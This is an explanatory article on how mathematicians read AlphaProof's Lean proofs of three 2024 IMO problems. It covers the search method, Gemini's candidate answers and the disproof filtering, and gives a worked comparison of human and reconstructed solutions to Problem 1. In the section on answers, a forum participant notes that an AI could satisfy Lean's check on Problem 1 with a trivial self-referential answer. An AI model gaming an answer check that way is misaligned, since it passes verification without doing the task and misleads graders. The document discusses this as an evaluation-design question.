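# How mathematicians have read AlphaProof's 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad proofs

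## What did AlphaProof produce in 2024, and who has read it?

AlphaProof is a theorem-proving program from the AI company Google DeepMind. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant in which a proof is code that a small trusted program checks. In July 2024 AlphaProof found Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the best-known mathematics competition for school students. Google DeepMind put the proofs online, and mathematicians and Lean users started reading them the same afternoon. They found baffling code and pointless steps, along with ideas that a human solver would recognise. Lean had checked every step, so the proofs' correctness was not in doubt. It is less clear how much readers can learn from them about the reasoning behind them.

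### The contest and the result

The IMO began in 1959. Each country sends up to six students, who face six problems in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory over two sessions of four and a half hours each. A complete solution earns seven points, so a perfect score is 42. At the 2024 contest in Bath, England, 58 of the 609 contestants reached the gold-medal threshold of 29 points, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024).

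AlphaProof solved Problems 1, 2 and 6. Problem 1 asks for every real number α such that, for each positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Problem 2 asks for every pair of positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all large enough n.

*IMO 2024 Solution Notes* (Chen, 2024) gives the full statement of Problem 6, which concerns functions f from the rational numbers to the rational numbers. Such a function is called "aquaesulian" if, for every rational x and y, at least one of two equations holds: f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y, or f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). Contestants had to show that there is a number c such that, for every aquaesulian function f, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values as r ranges over the rational numbers. They also had to find the smallest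 such c. Only five contestants solved the problem.

AlphaProof's three proofs earned 21 points, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, earned seven more for the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems, Problems 3 and 5. The total of 28 points is at the top of the silver-medal range.

The students had nine hours in all, and AlphaProof took much longer. Google DeepMind's announcement gave a time of up to three days. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* article that describes the method, put each of the three solutions at two to three days. Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024) gave more than 60 hours for some problems. It also quoted Timothy Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who graded the proofs, who thought human competitors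 would undoubtedly have scored higher with that much time per problem.

### Reading a little Lean

A Lean file states a theorem and then proves it. While someone is writing the proof, Lean displays the current goal, which is the statement that still needs a proof, and the hypotheses available at that point. The writer advances the proof with tactics, which are commands that either prove the goal or transform it into simpler goals.

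Hubert and colleagues use a very small example, the claim that for any two statements P and Q, if "P and Q" is true then so is "Q and P". In Lean, ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". `Prop` marks P and Q as statements, and `by` opens a proof made of tactics.

```
theorem swap : ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P := by
  intro P Q h
  simp [h]
```

The proof has two tactics, and the goal changes after each.

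| Point in the proof | Hypotheses | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | none | ∀ P Q : Prop, P ∧ Q → Q ∧ P |
| After `intro P Q h` | P and Q are statements; h says P ∧ Q | Q ∧ P |
| After `simp [h]` | | no goals left |

The tactic `intro` corresponds to a mathematician writing "let P and Q be statements, and suppose that both are true". It moves the assumption into the list of hypotheses under the name h. The tactic `simp` then uses h to simplify the goal. Since h is the assumption that both P and Q are true, the goal reduces to something trivially true and disappears.

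A more patient writer could replace the last line with three others:

```
  constructor
  exact h.2
  exact h.1
```

Here `constructor` splits the goal Q ∧ P into two goals, Q and P. The second half of h proves Q, and the first half proves P. Lean accepts both versions, but a human reader learns more from the longer one because it shows why the theorem is true, while `simp` does the same work without showing the steps.

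Tactics build a proof term, which is checked by Lean's kernel, the small trusted program at its core. For the example above, the proof term is a function that takes a pair of proofs and returns them in the opposite order. Layout, names and elegance do not affect the check. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands for a missing piece of a proof, so a proof that contains it is incomplete.

Most serious proofs build on Mathlib, a large human-written library of formal mathematics that supplies definitions, theorems and ready-made tactics. A proof can use any theorem in the library by name. Some tactics, called automation tactics, run their own search or decision procedure to close a goal. `linarith` handles inequalities that follow by adding up known ones, and `omega` handles linear arithmetic with whole numbers. `nlinarith` extends `linarith` by also multiplying known facts together, then looking for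 a combination that contradicts the negation of the goal.

One of AlphaProof's shorter proofs, which Hubert and colleagues print in their supplement, shows how much an automation tactic can absorb. Problem 2 of the 2020 IMO gives four positive real numbers a ≥ b ≥ c ≥ d with sum 1, and asks for a proof that

(a + 2b + 3c + 4d) · aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ < 1.

AlphaProof's proof has two steps. The first takes from Mathlib the weighted inequality between geometric and arithmetic means, and `linarith` confirms several of the conditions that the theorem requires. With a, b, c and d serving both as the numbers and as their own weights, the inequality gives

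aᵃ · bᵇ · cᶜ · dᵈ ≤ a² + b² + c² + d².

This removes the awkward exponents. The second step completes the proof with a single call to `nlinarith`, with that inequality and four facts about the cubes of a − b, b − c, c − d and 1 − a as hints. The file shows which facts went into this step, but not how the tactic combined them. To find that out, a reader has to work the algebra by hand or inspect the proof term.

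The statement of an Olympiad problem needs only a few more symbols. In lightly simplified form, Problem 1 of 2024 is the claim that two sets are equal:

```
{α : ℝ | ∀ n > 0, (n : ℤ) ∣ ∑ i in Finset.Icc 1 n, ⌊i * α⌋}
  = {α : ℝ | ∃ k : ℤ, Even k ∧ α = k}
```

The upper set contains the real numbers α that satisfy the problem's condition. `Finset.Icc 1 n` means the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the vertical stroke after `(n : ℤ)` means "divides". The lower set contains the even integers and is the answer to the problem. The system supplied this answer, as a team member confirmed in *The set of all even numbers*, a forum discussion opened by AaronHu (2024).

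### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

As soon as the 2024 problems came out, Lean experts translated the five non-geometry problems by hand. The judges had indicated beforehand that they cared mainly about whether the system could solve the formal statements, and less about whether it could translate them. Problem 5 was hard to state in Lean, and the experts' attempts on the first day failed. In a side experiment, the team tried autoformalization, the automatic translation of a problem from ordinary language into Lean. Hubert and colleagues report that it succeeded on Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof went on to solve, so software could have done the human translators' work on those problems.

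The core of AlphaProof is its prover network, a neural network with 3 billion parameters. It takes the current goal as text and outputs several tactics to try, along with an estimate of how many steps the proof still needs. A tree search uses both. It starts with the theorem as its only goal, takes a batch of tactics from the network (six, in the published settings) and runs each in Lean. The search discards tactics that fail and merges those that lead to the same goal. Each remaining tactic opens a branch to a new goal, for which the network can propose further tactics.

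The search can leave one line of attack unfinished, try others and return to it later. If a tactic splits a goal into several, each needs its own proof, and the search prioritizes the one that looks hardest. It stops when it has a complete proof or disproof, or when it has used up its allotted computation. Lean then rechecks the whole proof from a fresh file, and a further check confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

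The network trained first on computer code and mathematical text, from which the team had removed all Lean code, and then on about 300,000 examples of goals and tactics from the human-written Lean in Mathlib. The third and longest stage was reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own attempts. Autoformalization had turned about a million problems in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, many of them imperfect translations. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from the attempts that worked.

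This was not enough for the Olympiad problems, so the team used test-time reinforcement learning, which is further training on variants of the one problem the system is trying to solve. A language model and a set of fixed procedures produce hundreds of thousands of variants for each problem over many rounds. Some are simpler or more general versions of the problem, some are possible lemmas, and others alter a hypothesis or the conclusion. A specialist copy of the prover network then trains on the variants and the original together until it solves the original. The team had halted the main training and fixed all settings before the contest problems came out, so anything AlphaProof learned about these particular problems came from those two to three days.

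The article describes the July 2024 version of AlphaProof as similar in method to the system it documents. Small settings, such as the number of tactics per batch, may have differed.

### What Google DeepMind released

The three proofs appeared on 25 July 2024 as web pages of Lean code with explanatory comments in English. Eric Wieser (2024), a member of the AlphaProof team, announced them the same day in *IMO results from Google DeepMind* on the Lean Zulip, a forum for Lean users and Mathlib contributors. When a forum member soon asked whether the AI had written the comments, Wieser answered that Lean experts had added them to help the public understand the proofs. One of those experts, who posts as llllvvuu, confirmed this and said that the proofs "can be a bit annoying to understand otherwise".

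AlphaProof produced only the code, so a comment that explains what a step is for records how a human expert later understood that step.

The *Nature* article, published in November 2025, reprints the three proofs and gives examples of the variants the system generates. Its supplement adds numerical settings and six more proofs, mostly of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. A separate file outlines the method in pseudocode. The team also published collections of formal problem statements, including Google's *The formal-imo benchmark*, which covers past Olympiads. In September 2024, Wieser said that the team had Lean statements of the unsolved Problems 3 and 5 but had not released them.

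No log of the three Olympiad searches, recording the tactics that AlphaProof tried and the goals that it abandoned, is publicly known. Each published proof shows only a single successful route through a search tree. The data statement in Hubert and colleagues gives locations for Mathlib and the benchmark problems, but not for the training proofs and variants, which it describes as products of the system. The article also mentions an interactive tool through which outsiders can explore the system, but experiments with it would not recover the searches of July 2024.

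Joseph Myers, the other grader, asked for this kind of record the day after the announcement, but for a possible test of AI systems on unsolved problems. He wanted developers to publish raw data about what their systems tried and what they found along the way, and added that such openness seemed rare in AI.

### The readers and their connection to the work

Gowers and Myers read the proofs as judges, having agreed with Google DeepMind to act as independent experts and apply the official marking rules. Lean had already verified all three proofs, and the judges gave each one full marks. Gowers is a Fields medallist who won an IMO gold medal as a student. Myers won two IMO golds and chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, so he knew the official solutions. He is also an experienced contributor to Mathlib and knew the conventions of human-written Lean.

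The other readers commented in Wieser's forum thread, and some read the proofs more closely than others. Floris van Doorn, a long-standing Lean user, posted the best-known complaints about the code a little over an hour after the announcement. He said he had read only the first few lines of each proof, so his remarks are good evidence only about those lines. Jireh Loreaux had commented about twenty minutes earlier, with more admiration, on the complexity of individual tactic calls. That evening, Kim Morrison, who works for the non-profit that develops Lean, offered an explanation for the strange syntax.

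Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, was a friendly sceptic. Within minutes of the announcement, he asked whether anyone can claim a silver medal after spending three days on one problem. He later argued that Olympiad problems, unlike research mathematics, need only a small, well-defined list of techniques.

David Renshaw, who maintains Compfiles, a catalogue of competition problems in Lean, spent longer with the proofs than most. He has a tool that animates a Lean proof step by step, and he had animated all three proofs by the day after the announcement. In August he published a video that goes through the whole proof of Problem 2, in a version he described as heavily cleaned up. The cleanup makes the argument much easier to follow, but it puts a second layer of human work between the viewer and the original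 code.

Wieser co-wrote the *Nature* article and knew how the system worked, but in July 2024 he could say little about it. When someone asked how a single step of the search worked, he replied that the answer probably belonged to the technical details that the team had yet to release. Google DeepMind's acknowledgements list two others in the thread, Bhavik Mehta and Luigi Massacci, among the Lean experts who advised on the project.

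Most of these readings are forum posts from the first two days. The people who wrote them knew Lean very well, but the method had not yet been published, and their explanations of the odd code were educated guesses.

### A human baseline

Myers wrote Lean proofs of Problems 1, 2 and 6 and submitted them to Mathlib, which keeps an archive of Olympiad problems. Readers who find AlphaProof's code strange can compare it with these proofs. In August 2024 Wieser told the forum that he believed Myers had written them without referring to AlphaProof's solutions.

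Myers's own account, posted later the same day, gives firmer grounds for that belief. Before the contest, he had written formal statements of the non-geometry problems on the shortlist and full Lean proofs for a few of them. These included the problems that became Problems 1 and 6, so he had proved both in Lean before AlphaProof received them. He wrote the proof of Problem 2 during the contest, following a simple solution from the mark scheme by the mathematician Ben Green. For the other two, he followed the official solutions. A year later, in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments*, Myers (2025) released his Lean statements of shortlisted problems that were not used in the contest, which fits this account.

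Myers's proofs are a limited baseline. Reviewers for Mathlib's archive require clean, idiomatic Lean, meaning the style that human Mathlib contributors use and expect. Myers was also translating solutions he already had, while AlphaProof had to find a proof, and nobody tidied its code afterwards. Differences in layout and syntax between the two sets of proofs partly reflect this difference in purpose. Differences in mathematical approach are more informative, although Myers's proofs represent the official solutions and not the full range of what human contestants wrote.

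The proofs look unfamiliar partly because of how humans wrote the problem statements. For Problem 6, Compfiles' *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 6* defines the word "aquaesulian" and then states the theorem, as a mathematician would. The statement for AlphaProof had to fit inside one theorem, so the team introduced the word as an unknown property and added a hypothesis that says what it means. A later guide for problem-setters, *IMO Lean formalization conventions*, criticises this practice as artificial and recommends separate definitions. A proof that starts from such a statement will have opening lines that look a little odd, even if a human writes it.

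## Did AlphaProof find the answers the way a person would?

The Lean statements also contain the answers, which the contestants' question papers did not. Problems 1, 2 and 6 each ask for an answer as well as a proof. The answers are the even integers, the single pair (1, 1) and the number 2, respectively. Contestants usually work on the answer and the proof together, since a half-finished proof often suggests the answer. Google DeepMind's system handled them separately. Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, proposed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof tried to disprove them.

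### Why a Lean theorem contains its answer

"Determine all real numbers α such that…" is an instruction, and Lean can only check proofs of statements. To turn the instruction into a statement, someone has to fill in an answer, as in "the numbers with this property are exactly the even integers". In the published file for Problem 6, the answer is the last character of the theorem. With the middle part put into words, the claim is:

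```
IsLeast {c : ℤ | for every aquaesulian f, the sum takes at most c values} 2
```

The sum is f(r) + f(−r). The set in braces contains every whole number c that works as a limit for all aquaesulian functions, and `IsLeast … 2` means that 2 is the smallest of them. Contestants had to find this value themselves.

Readers knew that humans had translated the problems into Lean, so some who found the answer inside the translation suspected that the translators had supplied it. That would have made the task easier than the one the students faced. Readers could not tell from the file, because a theorem looks the same whoever chose its answer. Unlike the 2024 files, Google's later collection of formal Olympiad statements marks each answer with the label `answer()` to show which part the solver has to find.

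### How the doubt was settled

Heather Macbeth, a mathematician and Mathlib contributor, asked in Wieser's forum thread within half an hour of the announcement whether the system had determined the answers itself or humans had provided them, which she called "easy mode". She guessed that it was "hard mode", because Google DeepMind had credited AlphaProof with "determining the answer and proving it was correct". Two minutes later Buzzard agreed, adding that otherwise he would have been "ripping the claim to shreds". He gave no source, and the company's announcement does not credit him.

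Wieser gave better evidence. Van Doorn wrote out the theorem for Problem 1 with an underscore in place of the answer, and asked whether AlphaProof had received something like that. Wieser said yes, "with some elaborator tricks" to keep the system from filling the blank with an expression of the wrong kind. (The elaborator is the part of Lean that works out what an expression means.) He gave an example in the August thread AaronHu started. If the system pasted in `Int`, Lean's name for the type of integers, the result would be a claim that nobody could prove or disprove.

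In posts on X, Gowers also addressed the suspicion. He said that there had been no cheating and that the program had not been told what to prove. By his account, it generated several hundred guesses, many of them equivalent, ruled out lots of them with simple counterexamples, and then worked on a small shortlist.

It was still unclear which program had made the guesses. Google DeepMind's announcement attributed them to AlphaProof, although its credits listed "final answer determination" among several "informal systems" with their own leaders. Jason Rute, who regularly contributed to the forum's discussions of AI theorem proving, at first thought that the proof search might have filled in the blank. In October 2024 he watched a talk by David Silver, an adviser to the AlphaProof project, and reported to the forum that Gemini proposed the answers. The *Nature* article confirmed this a year later.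 Gemini therefore came up with the even integers, the pair (1, 1) and the number 2, and AlphaProof tested these and other candidates until it proved that these were right.

### From 500 candidates to one answer

Hubert and colleagues report that the experts who translated the problems put Lean's placeholder `sorry` where the answer belonged. The team then prompted the public version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could write and run Python programs, with handwritten examples and generated 500 candidate answers. The aim was to include the correct answer, even if most of the candidates were wrong.

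This worked for all four problems that needed an answer, including Problem 5. As Chen gives it, that problem asks for the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a snail can reach the last row of a board, wherever the monsters on it are. Gemini's candidates included the right number, but AlphaProof never proved it and earned no points for the problem.

AlphaProof next searched for a disproof of each candidate, for up to ten minutes. A disproof is a Lean proof that the completed statement is false, so this step could not eliminate a correct answer. It could easily leave wrong ones in place, since failing to find a disproof does not show that a candidate is correct. The results varied greatly between problems. The last column below is calculated by treating all 500 candidates as wrong, so it gives a rough upper limit.

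| Problem | Correct answer | Wrong candidates disproved | Wrong candidates left, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the even integers | 99% | about 5 |
| 2 | the pair (1, 1) | 98% | about 10 |
| 6 | 2 | 7% | about 465 |

The mathematics of Problem 6 suggests why AlphaProof refuted so few of the wrong candidate answers. A guess of 0 is easy to refute because the function f(x) = x is aquaesulian and gives f(r) + f(−r) one value, 0. To refute a guess of 1, the system needs an aquaesulian function for which the sum takes at least two values, and finding one is a large part of the problem. To refute a guess of 3 or more, it has to prove that some smaller limit holds for every aquaesulian function. Almost any refutation therefore requires much of the solution, and ten minutes of search was rarely enough to find it.

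Wrong answers to Problem 2 are easier to rule out. Suppose a candidate answer includes the pair a = 1, b = 2. The two numbers in the problem are then 1ⁿ + 2, which is always 3, and 2ⁿ + 1. Their greatest common divisor is 3 when n is odd and 1 when n is even. The problem requires this divisor to be constant once n is large enough, so this one pair rules out the candidate.

Hubert and colleagues describe no further rule for choosing among the remaining candidates. AlphaProof attempted full proofs for them, which involved days of test-time training, and a completed proof established the answer. In Problem 6, for instance, a proof that 2 is the smallest limit rules out every other number. Gowers's "small shortlist" fits the figures for Problems 1 and 2 well. For Problem 6 it makes sense only if many of the remaining guesses were repeats of the same few numbers, which is plausible when the answer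 is a single whole number. The article does not say how long the shortlist was for any problem.

Lean also has no standard for what counts as an answer. Mario Carneiro, a Lean expert, asked in AaronHu's thread what would stop an AI from answering Problem 1 with "the set of numbers that satisfy the condition in the question". Lean would accept a one-word proof, since anything equals itself. Wieser asked in reply what stops a human contestant from doing the same. Contestants know that a judge would give no points for it, and human judges also marked the AI's answers. Myers thought Problem 1 showed why fully automatic marking is difficult, because there are several reasonable ways to write its answer. The fully simplified form of the answer is clear for Problems 2, 5 and 6.

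### Finding the even integers by hand

In Problem 1, ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ has to be a multiple of n for every n. A person would probably start with small whole numbers. When α = 0, every term is 0, so 0 works. When α = 1 and n = 2, the sum is 1 + 2 = 3, which is odd, so 1 fails. When α = 2, the sum is 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is always a multiple of n, so 2 works. When α = 3 and n = 2, the sum is 3 + 6 = 9, which is odd, so 3 fails.

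For any whole number m, the sum at n = 2 is m + 2m = 3m, which is even only when m is even. So every odd integer fails for the same reason 1 does.

Fractions take a little more care. One half fails at n = 2, where the sum is 0 + 1. One and a half passes at n = 2, where the sum is 1 + 3 = 4, but fails at n = 3, where it is 8. 0.01 passes up to n = 99, because all the terms are 0, but fails at n = 100, where the sum is 1. Every number between 0 and 1 fails in the same way at its first nonzero term.

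The calculation for α = 2 also shows that adding 2 to any α adds n(n + 1) to the sum, which does not affect whether n divides it. So α and α + 2 either both work or both fail, and it is enough to study an interval of length 2. The person now has a convincing guess and the beginnings of a proof.

In its elimination stage, AlphaProof works on whole answers. It can disprove a candidate such as "all integers" by showing that 1 fails at n = 2, just as a person would. To disprove "only 0", it has to show that some other number, such as 2, passes for every n, which requires a short general argument as well as a calculation. Each disproof only removes one entry from the list of candidates, so if "all odd integers" is also on the list, it gets its own search.

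### How different is this from human guessing?

Gowers called this way of finding answers "quite a bit more brute-force-like" than what a mathematician would do. A later section considers whether the phrase also describes the search for proofs.

People also guess and check, and the most obvious difference is the number of guesses. Spending ten minutes on each of 500 candidates would take a single machine more than 80 hours, while a contestant has four and a half hours for three problems. But the total is little evidence of how good the guesses were. Hubert and colleagues report that the correct answer was among the 500, and don't give a figure for how often it appeared. Without that figure, we can't tell whether Gemini produced "the even integers" only once, which would make the large number essential, or in every third response, which would make most of the other guesses unnecessary.

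Gemini had learned from a great deal of human writing and could run programs, so it would also be wrong to picture it running through every possible answer in order. A short Python script could carry out much the same trials as those above by testing many values of α and printing the ones that pass, and a single response could contain several rounds of trial and correction. The article does not describe what Gemini's programs did, but this part of the process may have been closer to a person's experiments than "brute force" suggests.

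The stronger contrast comes after a guess fails. A person who sees "all integers" fail at α = 1 will look at why, and the reason points towards the even integers. In the published procedure, AlphaProof sends nothing back to Gemini, including which candidates it disproved and which counterexamples it used. Andy Jiang, another forum member, wondered in July 2024 whether the eliminated answers might feed into the problems the system trained on during the contest. The article does not list eliminated answers among the sources of those problems, and the training came after Gemini had made its guesses.

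Partial proofs play no part in the guessing either. In Problem 1, noticing that α and α + 2 behave alike narrows the search for the answer and later shortens the proof. In Problem 6, a person who has proved that there are at most two values knows that the answer is 1 or 2 and can focus on deciding which. AlphaProof might well prove facts of this kind while working on a candidate, but the procedure has no step that uses them to find a better one. This made little difference in Problems 1 and 2, where easily found counterexamples eliminated almost all the wrong guesses. It mattered more in Problem 6, where most of the wrong guesses were not eliminated this way and only the full proof could identify the right one.

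None of this is visible in the finished proofs. In November 2025 Oliver Tacmon, a reader in the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025), pointed out that the proof of Problem 2 shows that (1, 1) is the only solution but leaves out the "discovery" phase, in which someone might come to suspect it. He asked whether Lean could express that phase. The next day he found the passage about Gemini in the article and withdrew most of his question. A person writing a polished solution can also give the answer in the first line and leave out the trials that led to it.

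## Problem 1: how does the proof about sums of rounded-down multiples compare with human solutions?

A proof that the answer to Problem 1 is the even integers has two parts. It must show that when α is an even integer, the sum S(n) = ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n for every positive integer n. It must also show that for every other real number α, S(n) is not a multiple of n for at least one n.

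The first part is short. If α = 2k for a whole number k, rounding changes nothing, and

S(n) = 2k(1 + 2 + … + n) = kn(n + 1),

which is a multiple of n. The second part is where solutions differ, because it has to deal with every odd integer and every fraction at once.

### A standard human solution

Chen first rules out the odd integers, which fail at n = 2, and then supposes that α is not an integer. Since α and α + 2 either both work or both fail, Chen can shift α by a multiple of 2 so that it lies between −1 and 1.

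Suppose first that α now lies between 0 and 1. Its early multiples round down to 0. Let mα be the first multiple that reaches 1. The previous multiple was below 1 and each step adds less than 1, so mα is below 2 and rounds down to 1. Hence

S(m) = 0 + 0 + … + 0 + 1 = 1.

Since m is at least 2, it does not divide 1, and α fails. For example, 2.3 shifts to 0.3, whose first four multiples are 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. These round down to 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the sum at n = 4 is 1. For 2.3 itself, the sum is 2 + 4 + 6 + 9 = 21, also not a multiple of 4.

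The negative case works in the same way, but Chen's notes of 26 July 2024 contain a slip. They take the first multiple mα at or below −1, count its rounded value as 0, and get a total of −(m − 1). For α = −0.3 this would make S(4) equal to −3, but the four terms are −1, −1, −1 and −2, which sum to −5. The choice of m is also wrong for α = −1/2, because the second multiple is exactly −1 and S(2) = −2, which is a multiple of 2.

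Taking the first multiple strictly below −1 repairs the argument. The m − 1 earlier terms are then all −1 and the last is −2, so S(m) = −(m + 1), which is not a multiple of m when m is at least 2. A human reader can make this correction and still follow the proof, whereas Lean would reject the faulty line.

The key idea is to shift α by an even integer and then look for the first multiple whose rounded-down value breaks the pattern. One well-chosen n is then enough to rule out any given α.

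### Other human routes

The IMO organisers' booklet, *Problems with Solutions* (2024), gives five solutions. The first writes α = k + ε, where k is a whole number and 0 ≤ ε < 1, and treats even and odd k separately. It does not shift α.

When k is even, the whole-number parts contribute a multiple of n to S(n), so the sum ⌊ε⌋ + ⌊2ε⌋ + … + ⌊nε⌋ must also be a multiple of n. If all the terms before the last are 0, then n divides ⌊nε⌋. But ⌊nε⌋ is at least 0 and less than n, so it is 0 too. By induction every term is 0, so ε is less than 1/n for every n. Therefore ε = 0 and α is the even integer k.

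When k is odd, the same kind of induction gives ⌊nε⌋ = n − 1 for every n. Then ε must be at least 1 − 1/n for every n, which is impossible because ε is less than 1.

The third official solution shifts α into the range from 0 to 2 and assumes that it is not 0. An induction then proves two facts together for every n:

S(n) = n² and (2n − 1)/n ≤ α < 2.

The lower bound is 1 at n = 1, then 3/2, then 5/3, and it approaches 2, so no number below 2 is above all of these bounds. Myers's Lean proof uses this argument. The Lean community's *IMO 2024 Q1* describes the argument as a decreasing sequence of intervals with an empty intersection.

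The remaining three solutions are further away:

- The second compares the divisibility conditions at n and n − 1. Together they make S(n) and n⌊nα⌋ differ by a multiple of n(n − 1). After a shift into the range from 0 to 2, the actual difference is too small for large n unless it is 0, and this forces α to be 0.
- The fourth considers the average S(n)/n, which must be a whole number. If α lies strictly between 0 and 2, the average eventually increases by at least 1 at every step, but it can never exceed α(n + 1)/2, which grows more slowly.
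- The fifth treats rational and irrational numbers separately, and for the irrational ones it uses a theorem about how evenly the fractional parts of α, 2α, 3α and so on spread between 0 and 1.

### A reconstruction of AlphaProof's argument

This account of AlphaProof's route is a reconstruction, and its match with the released Lean code is unconfirmed. The proof is complete, and a reader can check it by hand whether or not the code follows it at every step.

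The reconstructed argument starts with the condition at n = 2. Since ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ is even, there is a whole number l such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ = 2l.

It then claims an exact formula for every later term. For n = 0, 1, 2 and so on,

⌊(n + 1)α⌋ = ⌊α⌋ + 2n(l − ⌊α⌋).

If we write f for ⌊α⌋ and c for l − f, the formula becomes ⌊(n + 1)α⌋ = f + 2nc, so the rounded-down multiples start at f and go up by 2c each time. The case n = 0 is the definition of f, and the case n = 1 restates the definition of l. The cases from n = 2 onward need induction.

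Suppose that the formula holds for the first n multiples. Their sum is

f + (f + 2c) + … + (f + 2(n − 1)c) = nf + n(n − 1)c.

The problem requires the sum to be a multiple of n + 1 once the next term, ⌊(n + 1)α⌋, is added. In working out remainders on division by n + 1, n can be replaced by −1 and n − 1 by −2. The sum so far then becomes −f + 2c, so the next term must have the same remainder as f − 2c. The proposed value, f + 2nc, has that remainder because replacing n by −1 turns it into f − 2c.

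Many whole numbers share this remainder, so the proof also needs bounds. Since α is at least f and less than f + 1, the next term is at least (n + 1)f and at most (n + 1)f + n. That range contains n + 1 consecutive whole numbers, and only one of them can have the required remainder.

It remains to check that f + 2nc is in the range. If f is even, the condition at n = 2 implies that ⌊2α⌋ = 2f, so 2c = f and f + 2nc equals (n + 1)f, the bottom of the range. If f is odd, the condition implies that ⌊2α⌋ = 2f + 1, so 2c = f + 1 and f + 2nc equals (n + 1)f + n, the top of the range. In both cases f + 2nc is the only value available, which completes the induction.

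The formula leaves α no freedom. Removing the rounding gives

f + 2nc ≤ (n + 1)α < f + 2nc + 1,

and subtracting 2nc from each part gives

f ≤ α + n(α − 2c) < f + 1.

Since α is between f and f + 1, the quantity n(α − 2c) must be between −1 and 1 for every n. If α and 2c differed at all, this would fail for a large enough n. So α = 2c = 2(l − ⌊α⌋), which is an even integer.

### Testing the formula on numbers

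For α = 2, the first two terms are 2 and 4. Their sum is 6, so l = 3 and c = 1. The formula gives 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, which are the multiples of 2, and the final equation gives α = 2(3 − 2) = 2.

For α = 1/2, the argument stops before it reaches the formula, because the sum at n = 2 is odd and so no whole number l exists. The same happens for odd integers. Some other numbers pass at n = 2 and fail later.

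| α | l | Value of 2c | First term where the formula fails | Formula value | Actual value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 2 | 2 | 3rd | 5 | 4 |
| −0.3 | −1 | 0 | 4th | −1 | −2 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100th | 0 | 1 |
| 1.99 | 2 | 2 | 101st | 201 | 200 |

In every row, the divisibility condition and the formula fail at the same term. For α = 3/2, the first three terms add up to 8. If the third term were 5, as the formula requires, the sum would be 9, a multiple of 3. For α = 1.99, the first 100 terms add up to 10,000. A 101st term of 201 would make the sum 10,201, which is 101², but the actual term is 200, so the sum is 10,200, which is not a multiple of 101.

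The condition at n = 2 determines 2c, the even integer that α would have to equal. This is 2 for α = 3/2 and α = 1.99, and 0 for α = −0.3 and α = 0.01. The later conditions only test whether α equals that integer, and a number very close to an even integer first fails at a larger n.

### How close are the arguments?

| | Chen | First official solution | Third official solution | Reconstructed argument |
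|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of α | Shift to between −1 and 1 | Split into whole and fractional parts | Shift to between 0 and 2 | Keep α as it is |
| Exact formula | None needed | One for even k, another for odd k | S(n) = n² | One formula for all α |
| Use of divisibility | At one chosen n | At every n | At every n | At every n |
| Ending | A sum that n does not divide | ε must be 0, or cannot exist | No number fits all the bounds | α = 2(l − ⌊α⌋) |

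The reconstructed argument is much closer to the first official solution than to Chen's, which needs only one failed sum and never describes the later terms. Substituting the two possible values of 2c into the formula gives ⌊(n + 1)ε⌋ = 0 when ⌊α⌋ is even and ⌊(n + 1)ε⌋ = n when it is odd. The official solution proves these same two statements by induction. The number l combines both cases in one expression.

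It also contains the third official solution as a special case. If 1 ≤ α < 2, then f = c = 1 and the formula gives the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, the first n of which add up to n².

The packing avoids the shift and needs no separate case for negative numbers, so the slip in Chen's notes can't arise. But the formula looks unmotivated. Readers can see what is happening when even and odd k are treated separately, but with the single formula they have to work out what l − ⌊α⌋ means. A human writer would probably explain that twice this number is whichever of ⌊α⌋ and ⌊α⌋ + 1 is even.

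AlphaProof's training is a weak explanation for such a compact formula. The training penalised every tactic and so favoured short proofs, but as Hubert and colleagues define the reward, a goal that splits into several parts is penalised only for its longest branch. Two parallel cases of similar length would therefore incur little more penalty than one, so the training did not strongly favour merging them.

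The formal statement may also influence how a proof begins. Myers's Compfiles version, *International Mathematical Olympiad 2024, Problem 1*, takes one real number α and requires a proof that it belongs to the answer set exactly when the condition holds. AlphaProof's statement equates two sets, so a proof must first turn that equation into claims about individual numbers, which adds some lines of code but no new idea.

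Several steps of the reconstructed argument suit automation tactics. Finding the possible values of 2c from the condition at n = 2 takes only linear arithmetic with whole numbers, which `omega` handles. The last step multiplies n by α − 2c, so it calls for `nlinarith` and a suitable choice of n. On paper, both steps take a contestant a line or two. But a person or program must first propose the formula on which the induction depends, because a tactic that closes goals does not supply it.

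### Could a contestant have written it?

A trained contestant could have written the reconstructed argument. It uses induction, remainders and bounds on rounded numbers, all standard Olympiad tools, and the first official solution has nearly the same structure. Calculating a few terms would also suggest the formula. Trying α just below 2 gives 1, 3, 5, 7 for as long as the divisibility condition holds, and trying α just above 0 gives a run of zeros. The argument is unusual in covering both patterns with one formula instead of shifting α or splitting into cases.

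*alphaproof and the imo* calls Problem 1 the easiest of the six and says most contestants solved it. AlphaProof's time on it was still in the same range as on Problem 6, so a problem's difficulty for students was a poor guide to how long AlphaProof would take.

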